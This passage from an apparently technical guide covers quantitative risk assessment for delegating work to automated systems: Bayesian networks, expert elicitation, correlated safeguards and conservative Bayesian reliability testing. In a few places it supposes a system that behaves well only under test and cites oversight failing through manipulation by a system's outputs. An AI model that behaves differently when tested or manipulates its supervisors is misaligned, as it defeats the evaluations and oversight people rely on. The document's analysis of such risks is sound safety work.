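The manager can also reason backwards from an error to its likely cause. Poor visibility accounts for 0.0020 of the 0.0029 errors per task, so if she knows only that an error occurred, there is a 69% chance that visibility was poor.

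### Delegating only in clear conditions

Since a tenth of the tasks produce most of the errors, the manager could delegate only when visibility is clear. Harm per delegated task is then 0.001 × 0.7, or 0.0007, which is within the limit.

For full delegation to pass, poor visibility would have to be much rarer. If v is its share of tasks, the requirement is

0.7 × [0.001 × (1 − v) + 0.02 × v] ≤ 0.001,

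which holds only if v is below about 2.3%. A dry month might meet that condition. In a winter month with poor visibility on 30% of tasks, harm under full delegation would rise to 0.0047 per task. Under restricted delegation it stays at 0.0007 in both months, because the weather only changes how many tasks the manager can delegate.

The restriction works only if something reliably distinguishes clear conditions from poor ones. A sensor that correctly labels every task in clear conditions can mislabel up to about 21% of tasks in poor conditions as clear before the harm from delegated tasks exceeds the limit.

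Visibility can also change during a trip, and a person needs time to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A site vehicle moving at 5 metres per second covers 100 metres in 20 seconds, so it should stop by itself when fog comes in.

The tasks left to the supervisor are a problem too. In poor visibility, supervised harm is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002 per task, which is twice the limit. The manager wouldn't notice this from the supervised average of 0.00029. She should consider stopping work in fog altogether.

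So far we have assumed that the vehicle behaves on site as it did in tests. To drop that assumption, the manager can add a behaviour node with an arrow to error. If she gives a 5% probability to a behaviour with ten times the error rate in clear conditions, harm per delegated task averages 0.001015, and even restricted delegation narrowly exceeds the risk threshold.

### Networks for ships and for AI misuse

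Ship researchers often use these models. *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* lists Bayesian networks among the two most common risk assessment tools in risk-based design. In *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs*, Bremnes, Thieme and colleagues (2020) used one to steer a simulated underwater vehicle beneath ice. The vehicle chose the most useful behaviour whose predicted risk was within a limit. The hospital's decision combines an objective and a constraint in the same way.

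In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) built a network to plan a route for a simulated 36-metre vessel entering the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway. Measurements such as water depth, distance to shore and the closest approach of another ship feed into nodes that summarize the encounter, the waterway and the environment. These nodes affect whether the vessel can still recover, which affects the probabilities of collision and grounding. Each accident has a severity on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and nearby rescue resources reduce that severity.

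The planner evaluates the network at points along every candidate route, using the heading and arrival time the vessel would have at each point. One evaluation takes about 0.19 milliseconds, so the planner can run more than 80,000 in the roughly 17 seconds available for a new plan.

To compare routes, Gezer and colleagues give the severity levels weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. They calculate the average weight for each type of accident, divide it by 256 to get an index r, and combine the two as

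risk index = 1 − (1 − r_collision) × (1 − r_grounding).

The planner rejects any stretch of route where the index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, even if the stretch is safe on average.

The planner's limit of 0.15 can't serve as a threshold for delegation. If the scale is taken literally, the planner would accept a collision that was certain to damage the hull, because a moderate accident of that kind scores only 16/256, or about 0.06. Gezer and colleagues set the network's weights themselves and did not calibrate it against accident data. They describe its outputs as comparisons between situations, not accident frequencies. The network can help choose between two routes, but an authority couldn't use it to decide whether the ship is safe enough to sail without a crew.

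An early version of a related controller, described in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022), chose a ship's machinery, control mode and speed. In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) compared such a controller with data from a crewed ship on two coastal routes and found similar speeds and manoeuvres. This provides some reassurance, but two routes offer few chances to observe the rare conditions in which accidents happen.

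Networks that model AI misuse estimate harm in money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine networks, each for a different kind of cyberattack. Each network starts from the benchmark score of the AI system available to the attackers. This score affects the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. The network combines these into an expected yearly loss.

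In seven of the nine networks, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of the time than with none. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set numerical limits, but notes that this would require many variables.

### Tables filled in by experts

Someone has to supply every number in the tables, often without data. The tables also grow quickly. A node with three parents that each have five possible values needs 125 rows. Gezer and colleagues avoided filling in each row by using *ranked nodes*, which generate a whole table from one weight per parent and a measure of uncertainty. However, a simple weighted average of the parents can't represent two conditions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

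Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity specialists to estimate the effects of AI in one of their networks. They approached 43, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. For each stage of the attack, they estimated the chance of success given success at the previous stage, because multiplying unconditional estimates would treat the stages as independent.

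The process takes weeks or months, and participants drop out. In a similar exercise, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), only seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question.

To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five imaginary experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences grew when multiplied through the network. In places, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the model's, and nobody knows which were closer to the truth.

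Averaging the experts' answers can hide a disagreement about whether the vehicle passes the test. Suppose one expert thinks the site vehicle errs on 0.0005 of clear tasks and that its safeguards miss 50% of errors, while another says 0.0015 and 90%. Averaging each entry before multiplying gives 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007, as in the original example. Multiplying each expert's figures separately gives harm probabilities of 0.00025 and 0.00135, which average 0.0008, and the vehicle fails the test on the second expert's figures. Murray and colleagues preserve such differences by drawing all the numbers for each simulation run from the same expert.

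Before consulting anyone, the manager should find out which entries could change her decision. Restricted delegation just meets the limit even if the safeguards stop no errors, since harm would then equal the clear-weather error rate of 0.001. If the safeguards stop 30% of errors, restricted delegation exceeds the limit if that error rate is above 0.00143. She should therefore focus on measuring the clear-weather error rate.

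She should also check which nodes receive data during operation. In *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026), the researchers supplied live values for only five nodes in the ship planner's network, including depth and distance to shore. The network also covers equipment reliability, but the planner would not have detected a failing engine from those five values.

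### Checks that fail together

In the site network, fog affects the vehicle but not the supervisor, even though she has to see through the same fog. If she stops 90% of errors in clear conditions but only 50% in poor ones, supervised harm is 0.0009 × 0.1 + 0.002 × 0.5, or 0.00109 per task, which is nearly four times the earlier figure and above the limit. Fog is a *common cause*, a condition that makes several things go wrong at once. The network can account for this with an arrow from visibility to the supervisor's check and separate estimates of her performance in each condition. A common cause that isn't in the network needs its own node.

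The same problem affects layers of automatic safeguards. Three independent safeguards that each stop 30% of errors would together miss 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Full delegation would then barely pass, with harm of 0.000995 per task. But if all three rely on one camera, which is blocked during 10% of errors, separate tests could still show each safeguard stopping 30% of errors overall, while together they would miss 36.7%. Harm would rise to 0.00106 per task, and full delegation would fail.

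Assuming that safeguards fail independently can understate the risk by a larger factor when the safeguards are more reliable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts with a safety technique that fails 1% of the time and notes that stacking independent techniques can reduce the probability of failure to 1 in 10 billion. That would take five such techniques. If a single event that defeats all five has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the true probability of failure is about ten million times higher.

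The risk of pairing a person with an AI system also depends on whether they miss the same hazards. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a researcher who finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70% will together miss only 6%. This multiplies 20% by 30%, which assumes that their misses are independent. If the assistant overlooks every hazard that the researcher overlooks, together they miss 20%, the same as the researcher alone.

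People also behave differently when they supervise a machine. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists predictable ways for human oversight to fail, including too much trust in automation, fatigue from repeated alerts, time pressure and manipulation by the system's outputs. If an update halves the site vehicle's error rate but the supervisor relaxes and misses twice as large a share of errors, supervised harm stays the same. A Bayesian network can include this effect by making the supervisor's attention a node. *Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a network by Thieme and Utne for underwater vehicles that connects the operator's performance with the autonomous system's technical performance.

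Safeguards with little in common are less likely to fail together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, separates safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organizations. On the site, that could mean using a radar, a camera and a speed limiter that works without either sensor.

The manager can also measure the joint failure rate by staging errors with every safeguard switched on and counting how many get past all of them. The staged errors should have the same mix of clear and poor visibility as real ones. If 367 out of 1,000 get through, she can put 36.7% into the table without assuming that the safeguards fail independently. The 95% range is about 34% to 40%, and full delegation requires a rate of at most 34.5%, so she would have to stage many more errors to determine whether the rate is low enough, or install a better safeguard.

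## Choosing the prior and testing the verdict against the worst one allowed

A harm model requires a failure probability, and getting one from 3,000 clean test orders requires a prior. With the uniform prior, the pharmacy system reached 95.0% posterior confidence and just passed. Other reasonable priors give results ranging from an easy pass to a clear fail. The chief pharmacist can choose one prior and defend it, or she can state only the part of a prior that her evidence supports and check whether the system passes under every prior consistent with that part.

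### Two default priors

The usual alternative to the uniform prior is the *Jeffreys prior*. For a failure probability p, it is Beta(0.5, 0.5), whose density is proportional to p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2) and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues note that regulatory guidance suggests this prior. The table shows the posterior confidence that p is at or below 0.001 under each prior.

| Test record | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
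|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 3,000 orders | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| 1 failure in 3,000 orders | 80.1% | 88.8% |
| 20 failures in 30,000 orders | 96.5% | 97.2% |

The choice of prior hardly affects the verdict on the long record with 20 failures, because that record limits p from both sides. Twenty failures would be surprising from a system that fails once in 10,000 orders or once in 500, so the shape of the prior matters only between those rates. A clean record limits p only from above. It is almost as probable at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 as at zero, so the posterior probability of very low rates depends heavily on their prior probability. The Jeffreys prior gives those rates more probability than the uniform prior does, and with it the system would have passed after about 1,920 clean orders instead of 2,994.

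The uniform prior is easy to explain, and it nearly reproduces the classical test, so a supplier who distrusts priors can check the result. Its weakness is that it is flat on only one scale. Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about the chance of getting through 100 orders without a failure. But a uniform prior on p amounts to a very strong opinion about that chance, because it implies a 50% probability that the chance is below 10^-30.

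The Jeffreys prior avoids this problem because the rule that generates it leads to the same conclusions whether the assessor works with the failure probability, its logarithm or the chance of 100 clean orders. That property is useful in a default, but it doesn't come from knowledge about pharmacy systems. Before testing, the prior gives a 2.0% probability to p being at most 1 in 1,000 and, by symmetry, another 2.0% to p being at least 999 in 1,000. Nobody at the hospital believes the second figure. The extra 3.6 points of confidence in the clean system come from the formula for the prior, not from any fact about the system.

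If the hospital uses a default prior, it should name that prior before the test, for the same reason it states the threshold in advance. With an 85% requirement, for instance, the system with one failure would fail under the uniform prior but pass under the Jeffreys prior.

### Priors that use what people know

An *informative prior* draws on evidence from outside the test. The chief pharmacist might use the performance of the supplier's earlier systems, the opinions of experts, or evidence about the design, such as a simple dose-limit check that engineers have verified line by line.

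Suppose she turns all this into a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has a mean of 1 in 1,000. The clean record then gives 98.2% confidence. One way to judge such a prior is to convert it into test orders, so that colleagues can debate a specific claim. A uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 999) after 998 clean orders, so she is claiming that her background knowledge is as strong as the evidence from 998 additional clean orders.

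Background knowledge rarely determines a whole curve, though. An expert may defend "I'm 50% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000 orders" but have no view on how to distribute the other 50%. Choosing a beta distribution settles that question without any evidence. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), choosing any particular family of curves is questionable for safety-critical systems with little or no failure data.

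Such invented detail can change the verdict, as the first two-value calculation for the pharmacy shows. It gave a 50% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 50% to 1 in 500, and the clean record raised confidence to 99.7%. Replacing 1 in 500 with a rate just above 1 in 1,000 would be equally consistent with the expert's judgment, but confidence would then be 93.7% and the system would fail the test.

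### The least favourable prior, step by step

*Conservative Bayesian inference*, or CBI, deals with the missing detail by assuming the worst about it. The assessor asserts only what she can defend. In the simplest version this is one statement,

P(p ≤ ε) = θ,

where ε is a failure rate better than the threshold and θ is her confidence, before the test, that the system achieves it. Infinitely many priors satisfy this statement. Together they form a *credal set*, a collection of priors that all agree with what she is willing to assert. CBI looks for the prior in the set that gives the lowest posterior confidence, and the hospital decides by that figure.

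Zhao and colleagues prove which prior it is. For a clean record of n orders and a threshold p* above ε, the argument goes like this:

1. Divide the possible failure rates into three ranges: up to ε, between ε and p*, and above p*. The first has probability θ. Call the probability of the middle range β, which leaves 1 − θ − β for the last.
2. Each range affects the posterior only through its probability and its average likelihood. Some single rate in the range has exactly that likelihood, so we can put all the range's probability on that rate without changing the result.
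3. The middle range is within the threshold, so any probability there counts in the system's favour. The least favourable prior has none, so β = 0.
4. The likelihood (1 − p)^n falls as p rises. To make the acceptable rates explain the clean record as badly as possible, put their probability at ε, the top of their range. To make the unacceptable rates explain it as well as possible, put theirs just above p*.

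What remains is a *two-point prior*, with probability θ at ε and 1 − θ just above p*. Bayes' theorem then gives

worst-case confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)^n].

(Strictly, this is a limit. A system that failed at exactly p* would satisfy the threshold, but the second point can be as close above p* as we like.)

For the pharmacy, let ε be 1 in 10,000. The clean record is 14.9 times as probable at that rate as at the threshold, so the test multiplies the odds θ/(1 − θ) by 14.9.

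| Confidence before the test that p ≤ 0.0001 (θ) | Worst-case confidence after 3,000 clean orders | Clean orders needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.3% | 830 |
| 0.5 | 93.7% | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 62.3% | 5,710 |

The system passes if θ is at least about 56%. An assessor with strong prior evidence therefore needs far fewer clean orders than she would with a uniform prior, even though she assumes the worst about everything else.

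The system passes under the uniform prior but fails under the least favourable prior with θ = 0.1, even though the uniform prior gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better a probability of only 0.01%, a thousandth of θ. The results differ because of where each prior puts the rest of its probability. The uniform prior spreads it over rates all the way up to 1, and the test rules out nearly all of those. Only about 0.1% of its probability lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, where an unacceptable system has a realistic chance of a clean run. The least favourable prior puts 90% just above the threshold. If the chief pharmacist kept only P(p ≤ 0.0001) = 0.0001 from the uniform prior, her worst-case confidence would be 0.15%. Almost all of the 95.0% therefore depends on the rest of the uniform prior's shape, which nobody chose because of evidence.

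### Vehicles, and claims that no record can support

The mileages for automated vehicles mentioned earlier (69 million with θ = 0.9 and 476 million with θ = 0.1, compared with 275 million for the classical method) come from the same formula, with ε set at a hundredth of human drivers' fatality rate. The two methods agree when θ is about 0.49, so an assessor who gives the vehicle a 50% chance of achieving ε needs roughly as much driving as under the classical method.

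These distances are enormous, but Zhao and colleagues also consider vehicles with looser targets, such as those used on farms or industrial sites. Their figures for these vehicles match the pharmacy's, with ε = 0.0001 and a threshold of 0.001. With θ = 0.9, such a vehicle needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, which a manufacturer can realistically drive.

The advantage shrinks as the threshold approaches ε, because a test can hardly distinguish two rates that are close together. With θ = 0.9 and a threshold of 1 in 8,000, the pharmacy would need about 29,900 clean orders under CBI, compared with 24,000 under the classical method. If the threshold equals ε, the two points of the prior are practically the same rate, and worst-case confidence stays at θ however many clean orders the system completes. The chief pharmacist therefore needs prior confidence that the system's rate is below the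 threshold, since believing that it probably meets the threshold isn't enough for the test to raise her worst-case confidence.

For thresholds stricter than ε, worst-case confidence is zero. If the hospital tightened its limit to 1 in 20,000, the statement P(p ≤ 0.0001) = 0.9 would still be consistent with a prior that puts the whole 90% between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000. That prior gives zero probability to rates that meet the new limit, and no record can raise a probability that starts at zero. A uniform prior would reach 95% at the new limit after about 60,000 clean orders, but only because it assigns some probability to those very low rates. If the chief pharmacist has grounds to do the same, she can add that to her prior statement. For example, if she also assigned a 30% probability to the system failing no more than once in 100,000 orders, worst-case confidence at the new limit would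 reach 95% after about 91,000 clean orders.

### A different worst prior for each decision rule

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Suppose θ = 0.5 and the hospital wants a lower bound on the probability that, after the clean record of 3,000 orders, the next 500 will also be free of failures. The worst place for the remaining 50% is now a rate of about 1 in 2,000, rather than just above 1 in 1,000. A system with the higher rate would probably have failed during the test, so the clean record removes most of that rate's probability. A rate of 1 in 2,000 is low enough for a clean test to be plausible, but high enough for a failure in the next 500 orders to be plausible too.

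| Where the prior puts the other 50% | Confidence that p ≤ 0.001 | Chance of no failure in the next 500 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| About 1 in 2,000 | 100% | 91.1% |

Each prior is the worst for one column and too optimistic for the other. Using the wrong prior makes little difference in the right-hand column, but it reverses the verdict in the middle column. Under that prior, the system is certain to meet the threshold, because a rate of 1 in 2,000 is within it. Any error from using the wrong prior is towards optimism, because the worst prior by definition gives a result at least as bad as any other prior in the set.

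### Asserting more than one thing

An assessor who knows more can add statements to the set. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let her divide the range of failure rates into any number of intervals and assign a probability to each. They then find the lowest predictive probability of no failure in the next m uses. Earlier explicit solutions mostly covered special cases.

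With a clean record, the solution follows the reasoning about 1 in 2,000. One rate is the most damaging, and it depends on the length of the test, the length of the future run and the stated beliefs. The worst prior puts each interval's probability as close to that rate as possible. That means at the rate itself for the interval that contains it, at the upper end for intervals below it, and at the lower end for intervals above it. The rate and the answer depend on each other, so a computer finds them together by repeated approximation.

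The confidence rule works similarly, except that its worst-case prior concentrates probability near the threshold. Suppose the chief pharmacist keeps θ = 0.5 and adds a 30% probability that the system fails more than once in 200 orders, because unacceptable systems from earlier suppliers were usually far over the limit. Her worst-case confidence rises from 93.7% to 97.4%, and the system passes. This more pessimistic assumption helps the system pass because the test would almost certainly have exposed such a high failure rate, and the prior can no longer place that 30% on the rates just above the threshold that the test can't rule out.

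Salako and Muhammad use their result to measure how strong an assumption a uniform prior is. They take the claim that the next 46 uses will be free of failures with 99.0% probability. Under a uniform prior, supporting this claim takes 4,602 failure-free uses. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, it takes 46,861. If there has been one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. As the intervals get finer, the worst-case number approaches the number for the uniform prior, so the gap comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within the three intervals.

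The result also depends on where the assessor draws the boundaries. Moving the upper boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 lowers the requirement for a clean record to about 39,300, and moving it to 1 in 100,000 raises the requirement again to 40,440. She should base the boundaries on her evidence rather than choose them to get a better result.

### When the record contains a failure

With one failure among the 3,000 orders, a single statement about ε is no longer enough. The allowed priors include one under which an acceptable system never fails. Under that prior, the failure must have come from an unacceptable system, so worst-case confidence is zero. Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find such results too harsh, and reply that confidence is zero because the assessor has asserted so little.

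She can avoid it by defending a lower limit on p. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues use 10^-15 fatalities per mile, since a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is. The hospital might argue that its drug database always contains a few errors, so that no system built on it can fail less than once in 100,000 orders. With that floor and θ = 0.9, worst-case confidence after one failure is 63.7%. With a floor of 1 in a million it is only 15.3%. A lower floor sounds like better news about the system, but it lets acceptable systems be so reliable that they can hardly explain the failure. (How much clean operation it takes to recover from a failure is a question for the period after delegation.)

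Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found another problem when assessing a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records failures without their type, the result is, surprisingly, more optimistic than if the type is recorded.

In the pharmacy, suppose a failure is either a wrong dose or a wrong drug, and that the two together occur at least once in 100,000 orders. If the log contains one failure of unknown type, worst-case confidence is 63.7%, as before. If the log records the failure as a wrong dose, the allowed priors include one under which acceptable systems only ever release wrong drugs. Under that prior, the failure rules out every acceptable system, so worst-case confidence is zero. Setting a separate floor for each type,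 at half the combined rate, raises it only to 40.2%. An assessor with the vaguer log would report 63.7% and believe it was the worst case, so the hospital should record the type of each failure. The distinction makes no difference if the record contains no failures.

### Robustness and conservatism

CBI is part of *robust Bayesian analysis*, which studies how much a conclusion changes with the prior or the likelihood. A robust analysis calculates the highest and lowest posterior probability in the credal set. If they are close, the assessor's uncertainty about the prior doesn't matter much. A conservative analysis tests only whether the least favourable value is good enough.

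Checking whether a result is robust to the choice of prior and testing it against the worst allowed prior can lead to different conclusions. With θ = 0.5, posterior confidence in the pharmacy system ranges from 93.7% to 100% across the allowed priors. A statistician might reasonably call that robust, since every prior in the set strongly favours the system. But the system fails the conservative test, because 93.7% is below the required 95%. If every prior gave a confidence between 60% and 61%, the result would be very robust, but the system would still fail.

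With *imprecise probability*, the assessor goes a step further and reports the range itself as their opinion. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. A single Beta(2, 2) prior gives a posterior mean of 0.36 for the probability of heads. They then let the prior's parameters, a and b, each vary from 1 to 3 and report a range of 0.31 to 0.38. That range is too narrow, because a = 1 with b = 3 gives 0.29, and a = 3 with b = 1 gives 0.43. Their main method applies the same idea to language models. It puts ranges on the priors for related kinds of task, such as programming in two languages, uses results on one to inform the other, and gives upper and lower limits for the model's reliability.

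For the clean pharmacy record, varying a from 0.5 to 2 with b = 1 gives a confidence between 80.1% and 98.6%. These priors are still all beta distributions, while CBI allows priors of any shape that fits the assessor's statements.

A larger set of priors gives a weaker conclusion. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) explains that having a correct set of priors is a weaker condition than having a single correct prior, so inferences from the set are more cautious. An assessor who assumes nothing about the prior gets a range from 0% to 100%.

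Another way to build the set starts from a complete prior and admits that it may be slightly wrong. In *ε-contamination*, the set contains every mixture

(1 − η) × the assessor's prior + η × any other prior,

where η is the share she is willing to give up. (The method's name uses ε for this share, which has nothing to do with the failure rate ε above.) At η = 0 this is ordinary Bayesian inference.

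A default prior that looks neutral can be much more sensitive to small errors than one that favors particular failure rates. If the hospital contaminates its uniform prior by 0.1%, worst-case confidence after 3,000 clean orders drops from 95.0% to 82.7%. With 5% contamination, it drops to 10.7%. The uniform prior puts so little probability on low failure rates that a small amount added just above the threshold can outweigh it. If the chief pharmacist's own prior instead gives 90% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10% to 1 in 100, contaminating it by 5% lowers her worst-case confidence only from almost 100% to 99.6%.

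### Nobody believes the worst-case prior

A critic could object that no one thinks a pharmacy system's failure rate must be either exactly 1 in 10,000 orders or slightly more than 1 in 1,000, so this prior shouldn't decide whether the system passes. The two-point prior also changes when the hospital changes its threshold or decision rule, which a real belief about the system wouldn't do.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) reply that the assessor doesn't need to hold the opinion that the two-point prior expresses. She could have held it without contradicting anything she knows, and if she had, her doubts after the test would have been justified. Her actual beliefs are the statements that define the set of allowed priors. The two-point prior is like the load in a structural test, which an engineer chooses because a bridge that survives it will survive lighter traffic. If the chief pharmacist finds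 the prior absurd, she can add her objection to her statements, as she did with the 30% for terrible systems.

The reply is convincing for a threshold test, where the hospital wants to know whether its confidence could be below 95%. It doesn't extend to comparisons of expected benefit, because worst-case confidence is a lower limit rather than an estimate. A hospital that used worst-case figures for the system and averages for its pharmacists would be biased towards keeping the pharmacists. When a decision combines a constraint with an objective, CBI should be used only for the constraint.

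### Where θ comes from

The more serious objection is that CBI replaces the difficulty of choosing a full prior with the difficulty of choosing θ. The pharmacy system passes at θ = 0.9 and fails at θ = 0.5, so a supplier will prefer 0.9.

Salako and Muhammad separate the two numbers in the statement. The target ε is an engineering target derived from the safety requirements for the whole system. The confidence θ is a judgement about whether the developers have hit that target, and it can draw on independent tests, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems. Formal methods for questioning experts help turn this judgement into a number. For example, an assessor might ask experts how surprised they would be by a particular pattern of failures. Nuclear risk assessors in the United States have used such methods where data were lacking. The methods make a judgement open to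 scrutiny, but they don't establish a single correct θ.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the pharmacy's ε and threshold for an automated vehicle, with θ = 0.8. For the pharmacy, that θ would give a worst-case confidence of 98.4%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system so simple that it may contain no faults. The assessor's 70% confidence is in there being no faults, which sets ε to zero. The formula then requires about 21,000 clean, independent tests to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. For very long records, assuming independence can give the most optimistic confidence the assessor's beliefs allow, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability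 Assessments* (2022).

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults. Suppose that 18 of a supplier's 20 earlier systems had a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 orders. With a uniform prior on the fraction, its expected value is 19/22, or 86%, and the pharmacy system passes easily. But to be 95% confident that an earlier system achieved that rate, with a uniform prior on its failure rate, the supplier would need about 30,000 orders from that system without a failure. Few suppliers will have that for 20 systems, and the new system also has to resemble the old ones.

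The chief pharmacist only has to decide whether θ is above 56%, because worst-case confidence rises with θ. A group of experts can discuss whether it is somewhat more likely than not that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 orders, and many disagreements about the exact value of θ won't affect the verdict.

She must make sure that θ doesn't already reflect the test results. Someone who was 50% confident before the test might see the 3,000 clean orders and offer 90% as the prior. Putting that into the formula would count the same orders twice and raise worst-case confidence from 93.7% to 99.3%. An assessor who hasn't seen the results should therefore write down θ and the reasons for it.

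CBI as described here searches only over priors for a constant failure rate, so it can't make up for a behaviour missing from the list. Suppose the chief pharmacist sets θ at 0.9 but also gives a 5% probability to the test-only behaviour, which in the worst case never fails in tests. Her worst-case confidence drops from 99.3% to 92.0%, which is too low for the system to pass. Even if she were certain that a system without this behaviour would fail no more than once in 10,000 orders, her worst-case confidence would rise only to 93.4%.

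## Gathering test evidence: how much is needed and when it counts

Small changes to the prior change the verdict on the pharmacy system because 3,000 clean orders are only just enough for a threshold of 1 in 1,000. A hospital can calculate how many orders it needs before it starts its next test. The usual formula assumes that every order is an independent trial of the same system in the same conditions, but real tests often violate this assumption.

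### The number of clean trials needed

A system whose failure probability is exactly p* has a chance of (1 − p*)^n of completing n trials without a failure. The tester wants this chance to be at most 1 − c, where c is the required confidence. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p*).

This is the classical answer. With a uniform prior, the test needs one fewer trial. The last column shows how long the test would take at the pharmacy's 2,000 orders a day.

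| Threshold p* | Clean trials for 95% | Clean trials for 99% | Time for 95% at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | under 4 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1.5 days |
| 10^-4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 15 days |
| 10^-5 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 5 months |
| 10^-6 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4 years |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 46 million | 41 years |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 461 million | 410 years |
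| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4,100 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% makes the test only about one and a half times as long, whereas lowering the threshold tenfold makes it ten times as long. For small p*, ln(1 − p*) is almost exactly −p*, so the formula simplifies to −ln(1 − c)/p*. Betschinske and colleagues show that the automotive standard ISO 21448 uses this version to set the distance a test vehicle must drive.

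A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system that fails on 1 order in 10,000 has a failure rate one-tenth of the pharmacy's threshold, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 orders. The hospital could plan a longer test that tolerates a failure or two. With about 4,740 orders and one failure allowed, a system at the threshold still has only a 5% chance of passing, but the good system passes 92% of the time. With about 6,290 orders and two failures allowed, the good system passes 97% of the time. The hospital has to choose the number of orders and allowed failures before the test begins, for reasons discussed below.

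### Harms too rare to test for

Engineers have worried about the lower rows of the table for decades. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible failure-free test could demonstrate it. The same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, so that the others could outvote one that made a mistake. The programs' small failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the programs fail independently, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would again take too much testing.

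In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars and calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Showing that a vehicle is somewhat better than human drivers takes much longer. According to Zhao and colleagues, the RAND figure for a 20% improvement is 4.97 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 225 years. A vehicle that good would be expected to have about 43 deaths over that distance. An estimate of the death rate based on 43 deaths still has a standard error of about 15%, so detecting a 20% difference takes about that many deaths.

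Prior knowledge doesn't help here as it did with a clean record. Suppose the assessor has 90% confidence, before driving begins, that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human. If 43 deaths then occur, the assessor needs 78.9 billion miles under the worst-case prior to support the same claim. That prior gives no probability to rates that are acceptable but short of the hundredfold target, so the observed death rate has to fall to about a sixteenth of the claimed limit before rates that meet the target explain it better than an unacceptable rate. This requirement is very strict, and an assessor who can justify giving some probability to the rates in between would need fewer miles.

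### The driverless record in 2026

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. About 50 million of those were driven after March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). At that pace, the fleet would have passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July.

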